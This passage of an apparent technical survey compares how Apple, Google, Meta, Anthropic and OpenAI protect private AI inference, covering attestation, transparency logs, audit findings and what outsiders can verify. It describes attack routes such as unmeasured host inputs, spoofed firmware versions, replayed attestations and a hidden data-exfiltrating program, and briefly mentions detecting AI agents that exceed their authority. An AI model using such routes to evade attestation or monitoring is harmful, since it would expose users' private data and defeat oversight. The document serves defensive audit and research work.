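Dividing the first gradient by the second gives x, the picture. The largest error in any pixel was 0.00000006, and the stored data took up about 48 KB per photograph. The method works this well only under narrow conditions, such as when the gradient is computed from a single picture.

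Husain and Nguyen do not claim that Apple does this. Their result depends on a client that accepts any logged release, and the two programs had different measurements. If both had been published, an auditor could have compared them and looked for the extra code. On a real PCC node, the stored gradient would also become unreadable at the next restart, so the program would need a permitted way to send it out before then.

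Husain and Nguyen recommend that independent reviewers try to catch such a program by checking which storage and network connections it may use. They also point out that reading the code may not be enough, because a model's weights can produce complicated behaviour that does not show up as ordinary program code.

### The move to Google's data centres

On 8 June 2026 Apple announced that some PCC requests would run outside its own buildings for the first time. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company built its new models with the technologies behind Google's Gemini, and that the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning, would run on NVIDIA graphics processors in Google Cloud. Apple's own servers continue to handle other requests.

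The new nodes combine Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell graphics processors with their own confidential-computing features, and Google's Titan chip, which helps protect the integrity of the start-up process (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*).

Confidential virtual machines normally rely on the processor alone to keep out the host software, which runs the physical machine. Apple considers that insufficient because a hostile host might still infer secrets through side channels. It therefore includes the host software and firmware in the trusted computing base, and promises to open them to inspection and keep administrators out of them. This gives auditors more to examine, but it also covers attacks that confidential virtual machines normally leave to the processor to stop.

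Attestation for any component that could leak users' data if compromised must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A criminal who stole Intel's signing keys could forge a report from an Intel processor, but the node would still need valid evidence rooted in another company's hardware.

Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. Without it, an attacker might tamper with a genuine Intel server elsewhere and use it to produce a valid attestation. The ledger makes it possible to check whether Apple has recorded a machine, in addition to whether its chips are genuine.

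Apple promised to publish all the binaries (the finished programs), provide public tools, and give researchers access to live PCC nodes in "research mode" through the bounty programme. This access would overcome some of the VRE's limits by letting them test real server hardware. The June announcement does not specify what researchers could do on such a node. Presumably phones would have to refuse to send real requests to it, much as a data owner's rule withholds the key from a Confidential Space debug image.

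### What Apple had delivered by December 2026

The service was running by the summer, but only as a preview. Apple said in June that it would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during that period, so the earliest users may not have had all of them. In July, InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) still listed the updated security guide and the details of the research programme as plans for later in the year. The contents list that ConductAtlas captured that month had no chapter on Google Cloud.

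In November, Husain and Nguyen still based their account of the Google Cloud system on Apple's June announcement, and the VRE they described ran on Apple silicon. None of these accounts mentions Apple opening a research-mode node. On this evidence, Apple had promised inspection tools for the Google Cloud nodes but had not yet released them, while the tools for its own nodes had been available for two years.

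| What an outsider needs | Apple's own nodes | Google Cloud nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Software images | Available, some after a delay of up to 90 days | Promised in June 2026 |
| A copy to modify and debug | VRE, since October 2024 | Public research tools promised |
| Access to live nodes | None for running the researcher's own software | Promised, in research mode |
| Design documents | Detailed security guide | Announcement published, guide update promised |
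| Source code | Selected components | Google describes an open-source host stack |

### Apple at both ends of the check

The most obvious objection to PCC is that Apple fills nearly every role in the attestation. It makes the chip that signs its servers' measurements, certifies that chip as genuine, writes the server software, maintains the log, and supplies the program on the phone that checks the measurements against the log. If Apple's hardware signed a false measurement, researchers could not learn what the servers were running by inspecting the published image.

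A third-party observer monitors the checks that new nodes go through before they enter service. Apple also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over the provisioning system, which prepares and certifies the nodes. These measures make it harder for a supplier or a rogue employee to introduce a tampered machine. They offer less protection against a decision by Apple itself, because Apple owns the process and hired the auditor.

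The Google Cloud extension partly addresses this objection because Apple does not make the processors used there. For the sensitive components, at least two independent vendors would have to fail or cooperate to produce a false attestation. This is an improvement, but it does not apply to requests that run on Apple's own servers. Apple also "retains complete control over PCC software", and its phones trust only software that Apple has approved. Husain and Nguyen add that users now have to trust more companies' firmware and supply chains.

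A second objection is that outsiders cannot rebuild the images from source. Dittmar and colleagues point out that Apple has published only part of the source code and that its builds are not reproducible. The programs also lack symbols, the function and variable names that would make them easier to understand.

An auditor can still link the image she inspects to production, because she needs no source code to calculate the published image's measurement and compare it with the log. The inspection itself is harder, because she has to analyse machine code and cannot safely assume that the published source describes it. The skipped signature check is an example of how she could go wrong.

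The extension improves on this only for the host. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla write that Apple and Google worked together on an open-source host stack for independent inspection. If outsiders can build it and reproduce the measurements that the machines report, they can be confident that the source they read is what runs on that layer. Neither company promised this in its June announcement, and Apple promised only binaries for the rest of PCC's software.

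The move to Google also led Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, to ask what would happen if Google had to comply with a government request that Apple would not have had to obey. If the design works, Google holds only encrypted requests, so it has nothing readable to hand over. It also could not secretly install altered host software, because Apple's approval and the attestation are supposed to cover the host too. Physical access is harder to prevent because Google controls the buildings. The ledger can help expose a machine that does not belong to the fleet, but a probe attached to a listed machine would not necessarily change any entry.

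## Google Private AI Compute: hired auditors and published fingerprints

In November 2025 Google launched Private AI Compute, a cloud service for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. According to Google's technical brief, *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the service runs Gemini models on data that phones used to process locally, such as the contents of the screen, nearby sound and end-to-end encrypted messages. Google published hashes, which it calls digests, of its server programs and showed more to auditors it had hired, whereas Apple lets anyone download the software its servers run.

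In its launch announcement, *Private AI Compute*, Google promises that users' data is "not accessible to anyone else, not even Google", but the auditors reached a narrower conclusion.

### The path of a request

Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, reported on a review that Google had commissioned from NCC Group, the firm that also assessed Confidential Space. They describe a request's journey roughly as follows:

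1. The phone proves to a Google server that it is a genuine device and receives a blindly signed token, as in Apple's system.
2. The phone connects through a relay that Cloudflare or Fastly operates, which hides the phone's internet address from Google.
3. A frontend server receives the encrypted request inside a TEE. It passes the request to a second group of protected servers, which chooses a machine to answer it.
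4. That machine runs the model on tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs for itself.
5. A third group of protected servers checks the answer against Google's policies and looks for copyrighted content before the answer goes back to the phone.

The ordinary servers use AMD's TEE technology. For the TPUs, Google built what its brief calls a hardened platform, with properties "comparable to a typical TEE". The platform relies on Google's Titan security chip and doesn't let anyone open a shell. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong post by someone who had spent a lot of time reverse-engineering NVIDIA's confidential-computing technology, reports finding little public information on how Google had extended the idea to TPUs.

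### Borg Prime checks on everyone's behalf

Before an iPhone sends a request, it compares the server's measurements with a public log. In Google's design, an internal system called Borg Prime examines the server's attestation instead. Borg Prime also coordinates all the other jobs on Google's network.

The phone's software comes with a public encryption key. Keystore, another internal Google service, holds the matching private key and uses it only for approved servers. To get approval, a frontend server sends its attestation to Borg Prime, which checks that the expected software is running in a genuine TEE and issues a signed, time-limited token. The frontend server presents this token to Keystore, which then does the decryption the server needs. Servers further along the path use Borg Prime's tokens to prove their identity to one another.

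A successful connection therefore shows that the server can use the right key, but the phone has to trust Borg Prime's decision about the software. In attestation terms, Borg Prime is the verifier. Google checks the measurements against "internal reference values".

This works well against a single dishonest administrator. If he installs altered software on a frontend server, Borg Prime should refuse the token, and the server can't decrypt anything. But if someone changed Borg Prime itself to approve the altered software, every phone would accept the result.

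### A hundred days of review

According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), ten consultants worked remotely on the project for a total of 100 person-days. They reviewed the architecture in April and May 2025 and carried out the detailed reviews from June to September.

| Work | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Architecture of the whole system | 21 |
| Encryption library, and attestation between servers | 20 |
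| Address-hiding relay, transparency log, limits on outgoing connections, and frontend source code | 44 |
| Writing and checking the public report | 15 |

The review excluded AMD's confidential-computing platform and the phone apps. The consultants did not examine the implementation of ALTS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between Google's servers. They considered the TPU platform as part of the architecture but did not later study it in detail. Borg Prime and Keystore don't appear in the list of reviewed components, although the whole design depends on them.

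Anderson and colleagues reported eleven findings, three of medium risk, four of low risk and four informational. Two of the medium findings concern the library that sets up encrypted connections. An attacker could use up the memory of a program that relies on it, which would interrupt the service but not expose anyone's data. Anderson and colleagues rate this risk low in their summary but medium in their table of findings.

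The third medium finding is that Google could link some requests to users even though the relay hides their addresses, because Google runs both the server that issues tokens and the servers that answer requests. If only one phone asked for a token and only one request arrived just afterwards, Google could connect the two. Someone who regularly uploads unusually large documents might also stand out. Anderson and colleagues consider timing the most prominent privacy risk in the system, because a lone insider could in principle exploit it and would probably not be caught. Google responds that the service has so many users that their requests are hard to tell apart.

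Google could also identify users by cooperating with Cloudflare or Fastly. The consultants thought this would most likely happen through a court order, and classed the finding as informational.

### Administrators, crashes and outgoing data

According to Google's brief, nobody has administrative access to users' data, even in a break-glass emergency. The consultants examined two lists of permitted administrative commands. The broader list, which allows tasks such as repairs, applies while a server is loading and is replaced by a stricter one once Private AI Compute is running. According to Google's documentation, returning to the broader list requires a fresh installation, so an administrator can't use that list to read data from a running service.

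Both lists seemed reasonable to the consultants, but they did not check how Google enforces them. They also acknowledged that they knew too little about Google's internal systems to judge whether the lists were complete.

A crash can expose data without anybody logging in, because the system often saves a copy of the failed program's memory, called a core dump, for engineers to study. Google had turned this off for the three programs that it says handle users' raw data. The consultants lacked permission to check this directly, so Google shared a screen and crashed each program while they watched, and none produced a core dump.

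However, Google's crash tool displayed the programs' error messages, which could contain users' data. Google replied that its systems remove everything except fixed text from log messages whenever a program is handling user data. It acknowledged that a bug could defeat this protection, though it has automated tests to catch such bugs. The consultants could not rule out that other programs received users' data.

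The auditors also reviewed more than 370 internal services that the main programs were allowed to contact. They found few obvious privacy problems, but the review was light, and some links to the services' technical definitions were broken. The restrictions only help prevent accidental leaks, because a malicious program could ignore them.

With Apple's virtual copy, a researcher can run such tests herself. Google's hired auditors saw source code that Apple's outside researchers mostly cannot see, but they had to rely on a demonstration for some of the most important behaviour. They recommended that Google have the running system tested to confirm that the controls in the design work.

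### Could any design keep Google out?

Anderson and colleagues conclude that users have strong protection against malicious insiders. Rogue administrators should not be able to access private data, even if they control the host software on any number of servers. The data could still be accessed if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so".

The consultants consider this unavoidable. An AI chip has to work on readable data, so whoever designs the chip could build in a hidden way to send the data out. Cryptography offers two ways to prevent this in theory. Fully homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted, and multi-party computation divides the work among several companies so that none of them can read the data alone. Both can handle simple tasks, such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more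 computation. Users therefore have to trust the maker of the chip, which for the TPU is Google. Given that, the consultants see no great loss in using Borg Prime as the gatekeeper, and Google already has procedures to protect it.

This is a good argument that users must trust a chip maker, but it doesn't show that the same company must also operate the servers, write the software and check the attestations. Apple divides these roles among several companies when its service runs in Google's data centres. NVIDIA, which makes the AI chips there, could still design a chip that leaks data, but it would have to get the data out of a building it doesn't control.

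Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp is another example. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the app checks the server's patch levels using data signed by AMD, whose signature Meta cannot produce.

Trust is still necessary when the roles are divided this way, but a secret breach would often require two companies to cooperate, or one to defeat the other's protections.

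The consultants equate two powers that are very different, even within Google: building a hidden channel into a TPU and approving a malicious server. To build the channel, Google would have to design it into the hardware and keep it secret from everyone who worked on or tested the chip. Approving a malicious server only requires a software change, which Google could reverse the next day. Anderson and colleagues describe the software route when they explain how Google could expose data in practice. In their example, Borg Prime issues a fraudulent token to a modified frontend server, which sends a copy of the data elsewhere.

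Google could make that route much harder to use secretly. The frontend server runs on AMD hardware, so phones could check AMD's signature themselves and look for the server's measurement in a public log. The modified server would then either fail the check or leave a permanent record. Apple's phones already check servers against a public log, even though Apple designs the chips in its own data centres and so has the same power over its hardware as Google has over the TPU.

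This casts doubt on the consultants' statement that they knew of no "commercially reasonable mitigations not undertaken". Apple had been publishing its server software for a year by then. Google evidently thought it could do more too, since its plans in the same report included letting experts inspect attestation evidence to reduce the threat of "undiscoverable modification of the system".

### What a hash is worth without the program

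Google adds the hash of each server program to a public ledger before the program handles any requests. An outsider can't tell from the hash what has changed, as with an Apple release whose image is not yet public.

The entry still commits Google to one exact program, and an outsider can count the releases and ask about unexpected ones. What else she can check depends on what Google makes available:

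| What the outsider has | What she can establish |
|---|---|
| The hash in the ledger | Google has committed to a particular program, whose contents she doesn't know |
| The hash and a live server's attestation | The server started with the program that Google listed |
| Those two and the program itself | What the program does, as far as she can tell from machine code |
| All of these, plus source code and a reproducible build | Whether the program came from the source code she read |

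At launch, the public had only what the first row describes. Google's *log details* describes a similar transparency log for the company's Android apps. People who use those apps have them on their phones, so they can hash an app and look for the hash in the log. They can't do the same for Private AI Compute because they have no copy of its server programs. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes an arrangement close to the one in the last row, in which auditors compare the hardware's attestation with fingerprints of public source code.

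Google's hired auditors could check more than outsiders could, but only because Google had let them in. Anderson and colleagues write that an auditor needed access to Google's internal systems to verify the software, so only Google and the people it admitted could tell whether someone had compromised a component.

The verification procedure, which Google was still developing, also had faults:

- The instructions did not explain how to recognise Google's genuine signing keys. A signature from an attacker's key could therefore have passed.
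- The checking tool repeated whatever text the user gave it. An attacker who controlled that text could make the tool display a false confirmation, and the tool would still report success. Google later said it had fixed this.
- It was unclear whether the log covered separate configuration packages, which may contain settings that affect security.

### What had changed by December 2026

In 2025 Google promised to let outside experts inspect attestation evidence, to open more code and programs to inspection alongside further audits, and to have its bug bounty specifically cover Private AI Compute. Its largest announcement the following year was about a new capability, a persistent memory that works across a user's devices. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) introduced it on 23 September 2026.

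Until then, the service had erased everything at the end of a task. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, explains that each user will have an encrypted database, and that only the user's devices will hold the keys. When the AI model needs something from the database, the device opens an encrypted channel to a TEE. The TEE decrypts the data in isolated memory, answers the request, saves any new information and re-encrypts the database. Google gave examples of possible uses, such as looking at assembly instructions through smart glasses and finding them later on a laptop, but did not present them as available products.

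Keeping the keys on users' devices protects stored data, because someone who copies the database can't read it. It doesn't protect against malicious software inside the TEE, which previously could read only the current request but might now also read months of the assistant's saved memories.

The memory also makes anonymity harder to guarantee. In 2025 Google stressed that a user's identity never travelled with the data, and the consultants noted that Google could not tell whether two requests came from the same person. But each user has a separate database, so the TEE needs some way to find the right one. An auditor would want to know who can see the link between a user and their database, and whether it connects that person's requests over time.

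Google commissioned another audit. Trail of Bits' *Google Longfellow* (2025), the security firm's catalogue entry for an earlier Google review, lists a "Secure Server-Side Memory Audit" of Private AI Compute from September 2026. The title suggests that this audit concerns the new memory design, so it may not fill the gaps that the 2025 review left around Borg Prime and the TPU platform.

The evidence of progress on the other promises is mixed. Pogorelec reports that Google published an updated technical brief, audit results and a tamper-proof public record of its server software. Devices "will be able to verify" that the software is authentic before they send personal data. This would be the most important improvement to the design if devices check the attestation themselves, because users would no longer have to rely on Borg Prime for that, but little will have changed if devices only check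 for a key that Borg Prime controls. Pogorelec says privacy experts have been invited to review the system, but doesn't mention rewards or downloadable server programs.

On 9 November 2026, Google announced the TPU 8tx, which pairs its AI chips (TPUs) with AMD processors. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* explains that AMD's technology checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it access to protected memory. Google and AMD call the TPU 8tx the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. This suggests that the "comparable" protection of 2025 did not meet that description, at least for the TPUs that Google rents to customers.

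AMD's involvement gives outsiders a root of trust that Google does not own, but Google still designs the chip that reads the data. By mid-November, the two companies had not published important security details. Google is aiming the system at businesses and governments and has announced no link to Private AI Compute. Some customers will be able to install the system in their own data centres, where Google would make the chip but not run the facility, a separation that Private AI Compute's users do not have.

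## WhatsApp Private Processing: what an audit before launch found

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so only the people in a conversation can read them, but an AI model on a server needs readable text. In April, Meta (2025) announced Private Processing, an optional service that sends messages to Meta's servers for AI features such as summaries of unread chats and writing suggestions. Meta promised to process the messages in an environment "where no one — including Meta and WhatsApp — can access them".

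The servers are confidential virtual machines on AMD processors, and NVIDIA graphics processors run the models. Before the phone sends a message, the app checks AMD's signature on the server's attestation. It also requires a signature from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, confirming that the hash of the server's software is in Cloudflare's log. This server, called the orchestrator, runs similar checks on the machines that run the models. As in Apple's design, the phone decides whether to trust a server, but Meta, unlike Apple, does not make the processors or keep the log.

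According to Meta's technical white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, last updated October 2026), nobody can log in to a production confidential virtual machine through SSH or a console. Engineers diagnose faults through a program with a small, rate-limited set of functions. Once the machine is ready to receive users' data, only approved kinds of log message can leave it. The diagnostic program and the log filters are part of the measured software.

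However, Meta's engineers still administer the host, the physical machine that each confidential virtual machine runs on. The host starts the virtual machine and supplies it with files, and several of the most serious flaws the auditors found were in how the virtual machine handled what the host gave it.

### What Meta gave its auditors

Meta hired two security firms, and *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes the review by one of them, Trail of Bits. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on it from 3 to 28 February 2025, with two of those weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code. They had full access to the source code, the documentation, and deployed machines, including the hosts. They assumed that an attacker might be a Meta employee with lasting physical access, and replaced the host software with modified versions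 to see how the virtual machines would react.

NCC Group's consultants spent 115 person-days auditing WhatsApp's message summaries in the first half of 2025. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that they mainly read source code and also ran some tests in development environments.

Neither firm examined the systems of Cloudflare or Fastly, which runs the relay that hides phones' IP addresses. Trail of Bits did not attempt physical attacks.

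### Twenty-eight issues

Hess and colleagues found no sign that the service made users' messages available to Meta or kept them after processing. They found 28 issues, however, and returned in April and May to check Meta's fixes.

| Severity | Fixed | Partly fixed | Not fixed | All issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Medium | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Informational | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
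| Total | 16 | 4 | 8 | 28 |

Trail of Bits writes that Meta made these fixes before launch and deliberately left the other eight issues open. Meta gave a reason for each. One of the open issues is that someone watching the network can estimate the length of an encrypted answer. Meta replied that exploiting this would take a sophisticated attack and would reveal very little about unidentified users.

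Another open issue is that, when some errors occurred, the app wrote the server's response to logs that Meta's engineers could read. The consultants thought these responses might be sensitive. Meta replied that it relies on code review and on collecting as little data as possible. The consultants rated the risk low, but an auditor should still monitor it, because the server's attestation doesn't cover what the app does with a response.

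NCC Group reported 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, left one open because of planned development, and accepted the risk of the other four. NCC Group and Trail of Bits both noticed that Meta could have given a chosen user a distinctive encryption key, which would have made that person's requests recognisable. NCC Group also found that the host could attach extra network connections to a virtual machine, through which private data could leave. That flaw is not on Trail of Bits' list. Since two teams with access to the source code produced different lists, there were probably flaws that neither team found.

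### Four gaps between the measurement and the running system

When a virtual machine started, it loaded environment variables from a disk of configuration files provided by the host. This happened after the measurement, which did not cover the disk, so someone who controlled the host could have used the variables to make the machine run additional code. The attestation would still have been valid because the measured software would not have changed. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables, whose values can have at most 50 characters and can contain only letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes.

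**The start-up measurement left out hardware tables.** An operating system reads these tables, known as ACPI tables, to learn what hardware it is running on. They can also contain instructions, which the operating system carries out. The host supplied the unmeasured tables, so a malicious host could have used them to gain access to memory that was supposed to be protected. Meta replaced the bootloader with one based on Google's open-source Project Oak. The measurement now includes the expected hash of the tables, and the bootloader checks the host's tables against it.

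**The app did not verify the firmware version.** AMD regularly fixes security flaws in the firmware that produces attestations, so the app required a minimum version. But it read the version number from the attestation report, which the firmware had written, so compromised old firmware could have reported a newer version. The app now checks that the version in the report matches the one stated in AMD's certificate for the processor's signing key. Each key belongs to a specific firmware version, and old firmware can't obtain the key for a newer one. NCC Group found the same error.

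Meta's original design left the phone's fresh random number out of the attestation. An attacker who broke into one confidential virtual machine and stole its encryption key could therefore have reused that machine's attestation on an unprotected computer and exposed many later conversations. The server now produces a new attestation for each connection and includes a random number from the phone's opening message. The app rejects the attestation if the number is wrong.

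The settings and the hardware tables were both unmeasured inputs, meaning data that affects what a protected machine does but is not reflected in its measurement. Meta responded by measuring the tables, and by treating the settings as hostile and checking them strictly. Trail of Bits recommends that developers either measure everything a TEE loads or treat it as hostile and check it in the same way.

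Measuring an input helps only if the check on it works. Private Processing loads some files separately, such as models and prompts, and is supposed to compare them with the log first. When Hess and colleagues altered one of these files, the check failed and printed an error, but the main service started anyway. Meta fixed this, and the service no longer starts after a failed check.

A server can also produce a new attestation while running software that is too old to trust. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that an attacker could have kept using an old server image with known flaws, because its proof of being in the log never expired. They listed it among their three most notable findings, while Trail of Bits rated the same problem informational. When Trail of Bits checked the fix, the proofs for server images expired after three weeks. Meta now publishes a list of withdrawn software every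 three hours, and the app checks that the server's software is not on it.

### Why comparing hashes would not have found them

An outside researcher who compared a live server's measurement with the log would have found matching hashes even while an insider was exploiting the unmeasured settings. If she had then run her own copy of the image on an honest host, it would have behaved correctly, because the fault appeared only when the host supplied something unexpected.

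Trail of Bits' consultants could test for this because they controlled the host as well as the virtual machine. An inspection environment for a confidential virtual machine should therefore let the auditor make the host misbehave, which doesn't require access to production. Meta's service had not launched, so the consultants could attack it without putting the public's messages at risk. Trail of Bits thinks Meta could have caught many of the issues itself by testing what happened when components failed or received malicious data.

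A skilled outsider might have found some of the flaws by studying the images, as Selmanaj did with the program that starts Apple's servers. But Meta had not yet released them, so before launch only Meta and the firms it hired could examine them.

Cloudflare keeps several logs for Meta, and the audit also found that the app did not check which one an entry came from. A Meta engineer could have put a malicious image in a test log that nobody monitored, and phones would have accepted it. The app now accepts entries only from a set of trusted logs.

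### An image that outsiders cannot rebuild

One of the two high-severity issues that Meta only partly fixed is that its server images are not reproducible. In February 2025, someone at Meta was still compiling the bootloader by hand, and the build process fetched the result from internal storage. A single engineer could have substituted an altered bootloader without anyone else reviewing it, and Cloudflare would still have logged the hash of the finished image. Hess and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that anyone, including Meta's own security engineers, would ever discover such a change.

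Meta has since automated its builds. Every program in the image now either comes from source code whose changes Meta tracks or must match a recorded hash. Meta also switched to vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. These changes make it much harder for one employee to add unauthorized code unnoticed, and they give hired auditors a reliable link between the source code and the image.

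Outsiders still can't build the image themselves and get the same hash, and in 2026 Trail of Bits described full reproducibility as a challenge. Hess and colleagues conclude that independent reviewers can't be fully sure of the system's security from source code alone. Bakos Lang and colleagues write that users have to trust Meta not to put malicious behaviour into the closed-source parts.

The other partly fixed issue is that the app could not tell whether a processor belonged to Meta. This matters because researchers have extracted signing keys from some AMD chips through physical attacks, and anyone with such a key can sign a false attestation. Meta now records a hash of each authorised processor's certificate in Cloudflare's log, much as Apple keeps a ledger of its hardware at Google. Outsiders can see which certificates Meta has listed, but not whether the processors have been tampered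 with.

### What Meta publishes

Cloudflare's log covers more than the server software, but Meta does not let outsiders inspect everything whose hash is in it:

| Item | Hash in Cloudflare's log | Access to the item itself |
|---|---|---|
| Server images and programs | Yes | "Eligible researchers", sometimes after a delay |
| Lists of withdrawn software | Yes | "Eligible researchers" |
| Identities of authorised processors | Yes | "Eligible researchers" |
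| AI models and their standing instructions | Yes | Private |

The delays apply to releases that contain security fixes Meta has agreed to keep confidential temporarily. Meta writes that the confidentiality period typically lasts up to 90 days but can be longer. Hess and colleagues had recommended a fixed maximum. For releases that Meta couldn't publish in time, they suggested that a hired reviewer examine the changes and publish the results. The October 2026 white paper includes neither measure.

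The log is also weaker than one based on a Merkle tree. Cloudflare signs, dates and numbers each entry, but the entries are not cryptographically linked. Cloudflare and Meta could therefore work together to show different people different histories, and researchers would notice only by comparing their copies entry by entry. Meta replied that this would take two companies acting together, and that future versions would not rely on trusting an outside company. In October 2026, Meta still described the log as simple. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that Cloudflare and Fastly have contracts with Meta and not with WhatsApp's users, so the ultimate deterrent to helping Meta is the damage to their reputations if anyone found out.

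### What a researcher without a contract can check

A researcher can begin with her own phone, where WhatsApp can record her use of Private Processing and export it as a report. This setting is off by default. The report contains the messages she sent, the answers she received, and the attestations of all the protected servers that processed them, along with AMD's certificates and Cloudflare's signatures. She can verify the signatures and get the log's entries directly from Cloudflare. If everything matches, she has good evidence that the servers that handled her request had booted software recorded in the log.

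She needs the image to find out what that software does. Apple lets anyone download its images, but Meta offers its own to "eligible researchers" without defining who is eligible. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta publish open-source tools for running the images on ordinary cloud services and comparing their measurements with the log. Meta writes that researchers will be able to study the released files in "close-to-production environments", but its white paper does not describe a public tool like Apple's Virtual Research Environment.

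She would also want to examine the app, because it makes the checks that everything else depends on. Anyone can download it, but its source code is not public. Bakos Lang and colleagues warn that verifying its behaviour would take considerable work.

The exported report is particularly useful for checking web searches, which the 2025 audits did not cover. By October 2026, the AI model could search the web when it needed current information. It writes a query based on the user's request and the relevant conversation, then sends it unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward it to a search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each request to five queries, does not attach the user's identity, and lets users turn the feature off. A server with a valid attestation can therefore send part of a private conversation to Meta, because the approved software is designed to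 do that. The report shows the exact text of each query, so the researcher can see what left the protected servers in her own case.

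## Anthropic, OpenAI and academic designs for inference closed to the operator

Apple, Google and Meta built their private AI services mainly to keep users' data from their own staff. Anthropic and OpenAI also have to keep their secret model weights from thieves, customers and cloud providers. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes how a TEE could protect both users' data and model weights during inference (running a trained model to get an answer).

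### A loader without secrets

The paper distinguishes three parties. The model owner has the weights, the data owner sends the prompts, and the service provider runs the machines. Each treats the other two as possible attackers. The processor needs readable weights and readable prompts, so the design brings them together only inside a TEE:

1. The model owner encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary cloud storage.
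2. The service provider starts a TEE containing a loader, a program that can run a model but has no weights of its own.
3. The loader sends its attestation to a key service. If the measurement is right, the service releases the key to the weights in a form that only this TEE can decrypt.
4. The user's device also checks the attestation, then encrypts the prompt with a key that belongs to the TEE.
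5. The loader runs the model and returns an encrypted answer.

Keeping the weights out of the loader helps auditors, because a company can show them the loader's code without revealing the model. One loader can also run many models and may rarely change, so an audit of it could stay valid longer. However, a measurement of the loader doesn't identify the model it is running. An auditor checking whether users get the model that was tested would need the system to measure the weights too.

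Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that every party must be able to audit the loader's source code. Users can do this only if the code is open. If the model owner and the service provider share it only with each other, users still have to trust those two companies. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that whoever builds the loader could add something to it. They recommend a reproducible build or, failing that, tools that compare the finished program with its source.

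### Administrators who never log in

A cloud provider's administrators who cannot log in to a virtual machine may still be able to copy it, shut it down or change its security rules through the cloud's management interface. The paper therefore suggests restricting that interface as well as remote logins, though it treats both restrictions as optional promises by the provider. Outsiders can hardly verify such promises. AWS designed its Nitro System to exclude operator access entirely, and checking this took a third-party review by NCC Group.

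An attacker can also get the weights through the key service. An attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account at AWS can, with one edit to the decryption rule, decrypt the stored weights without touching the machine that runs the model. The model owner could avoid this by running the key service on its own hardware or inside the TEE, but would then have to engineer it securely. For especially risky models, the paper suggests keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

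Retired software is also a risk. If the key service still accepts an old loader with a known flaw, an attacker can start that loader and exploit the flaw to reach the weights. WhatsApp's auditors found a similar problem with old server images.

The paper leaves out several things an auditor would need. It doesn't cover training, fine-tuning or interpretability research, which studies a model's internal computations, so it offers no plan for white-box audits inside the TEE. It also excludes the security of connections between AI chips, although the largest models need many chips. The paper describes a design rather than a running service, and Anthropic presents it as research towards protecting its weights and users' data.

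### OpenAI's alerts without the text

The paper has no method for detecting misuse, which is harder when the company can't read what users send. On 19 August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a possible answer to this problem. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing checks for customers with zero data retention look at each interaction separately. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack.

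An automated system reads related interactions for signs of misuse, or of an AI agent exceeding its authority. To find these patterns, it has to compare new requests with old ones, so somebody has to store the old ones. Under Private Safety Processing, the customer stores them on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the text itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

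If the system finds something, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff don't see any text, even flagged text, unless the customer shares it, for example to appeal. However, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because US law requires it to report such material.

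Outsiders can verify little of this from the announcement. A customer knows where its text is stored and who holds the keys, but can't see what OpenAI's system does with the text after reading it. The system could, in principle, send out more than a category and a severity. A customer could rule that out only by inspecting the code and checking that the inspected code is what's running. The announcement mentions neither published code nor attestation.

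OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September. Its developer documentation has since listed the service, which requires customers to set up storage they control. In *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), CBINEWS quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, who considers the architecture entirely feasible and verification the difficult part.

### Private Inference reaches its first customers

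OpenAI's Private Safety Processing limits who can read stored text, and its Private Inference is meant to isolate text while the model processes it. OpenAI introduced both as parts of Private Intelligence, a package for businesses. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) dates the introduction to 29 September.

On 25 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of customers had begun testing Private Inference. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), the product page listed it as an alpha, an early test version, and OpenAI had not announced a price. Faisal adds that OpenAI was still expanding its confidential-computing capacity and had given no date for general release.

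OpenAI describes the machines as "attested confidential environments", so customers should eventually receive some evidence of what is running. Neither news report mentions published server software, a public log or an outside audit. At the end of November, Private Inference was therefore a limited trial, and outsiders had no known way to check its central promise.

### When nobody keeps the evidence

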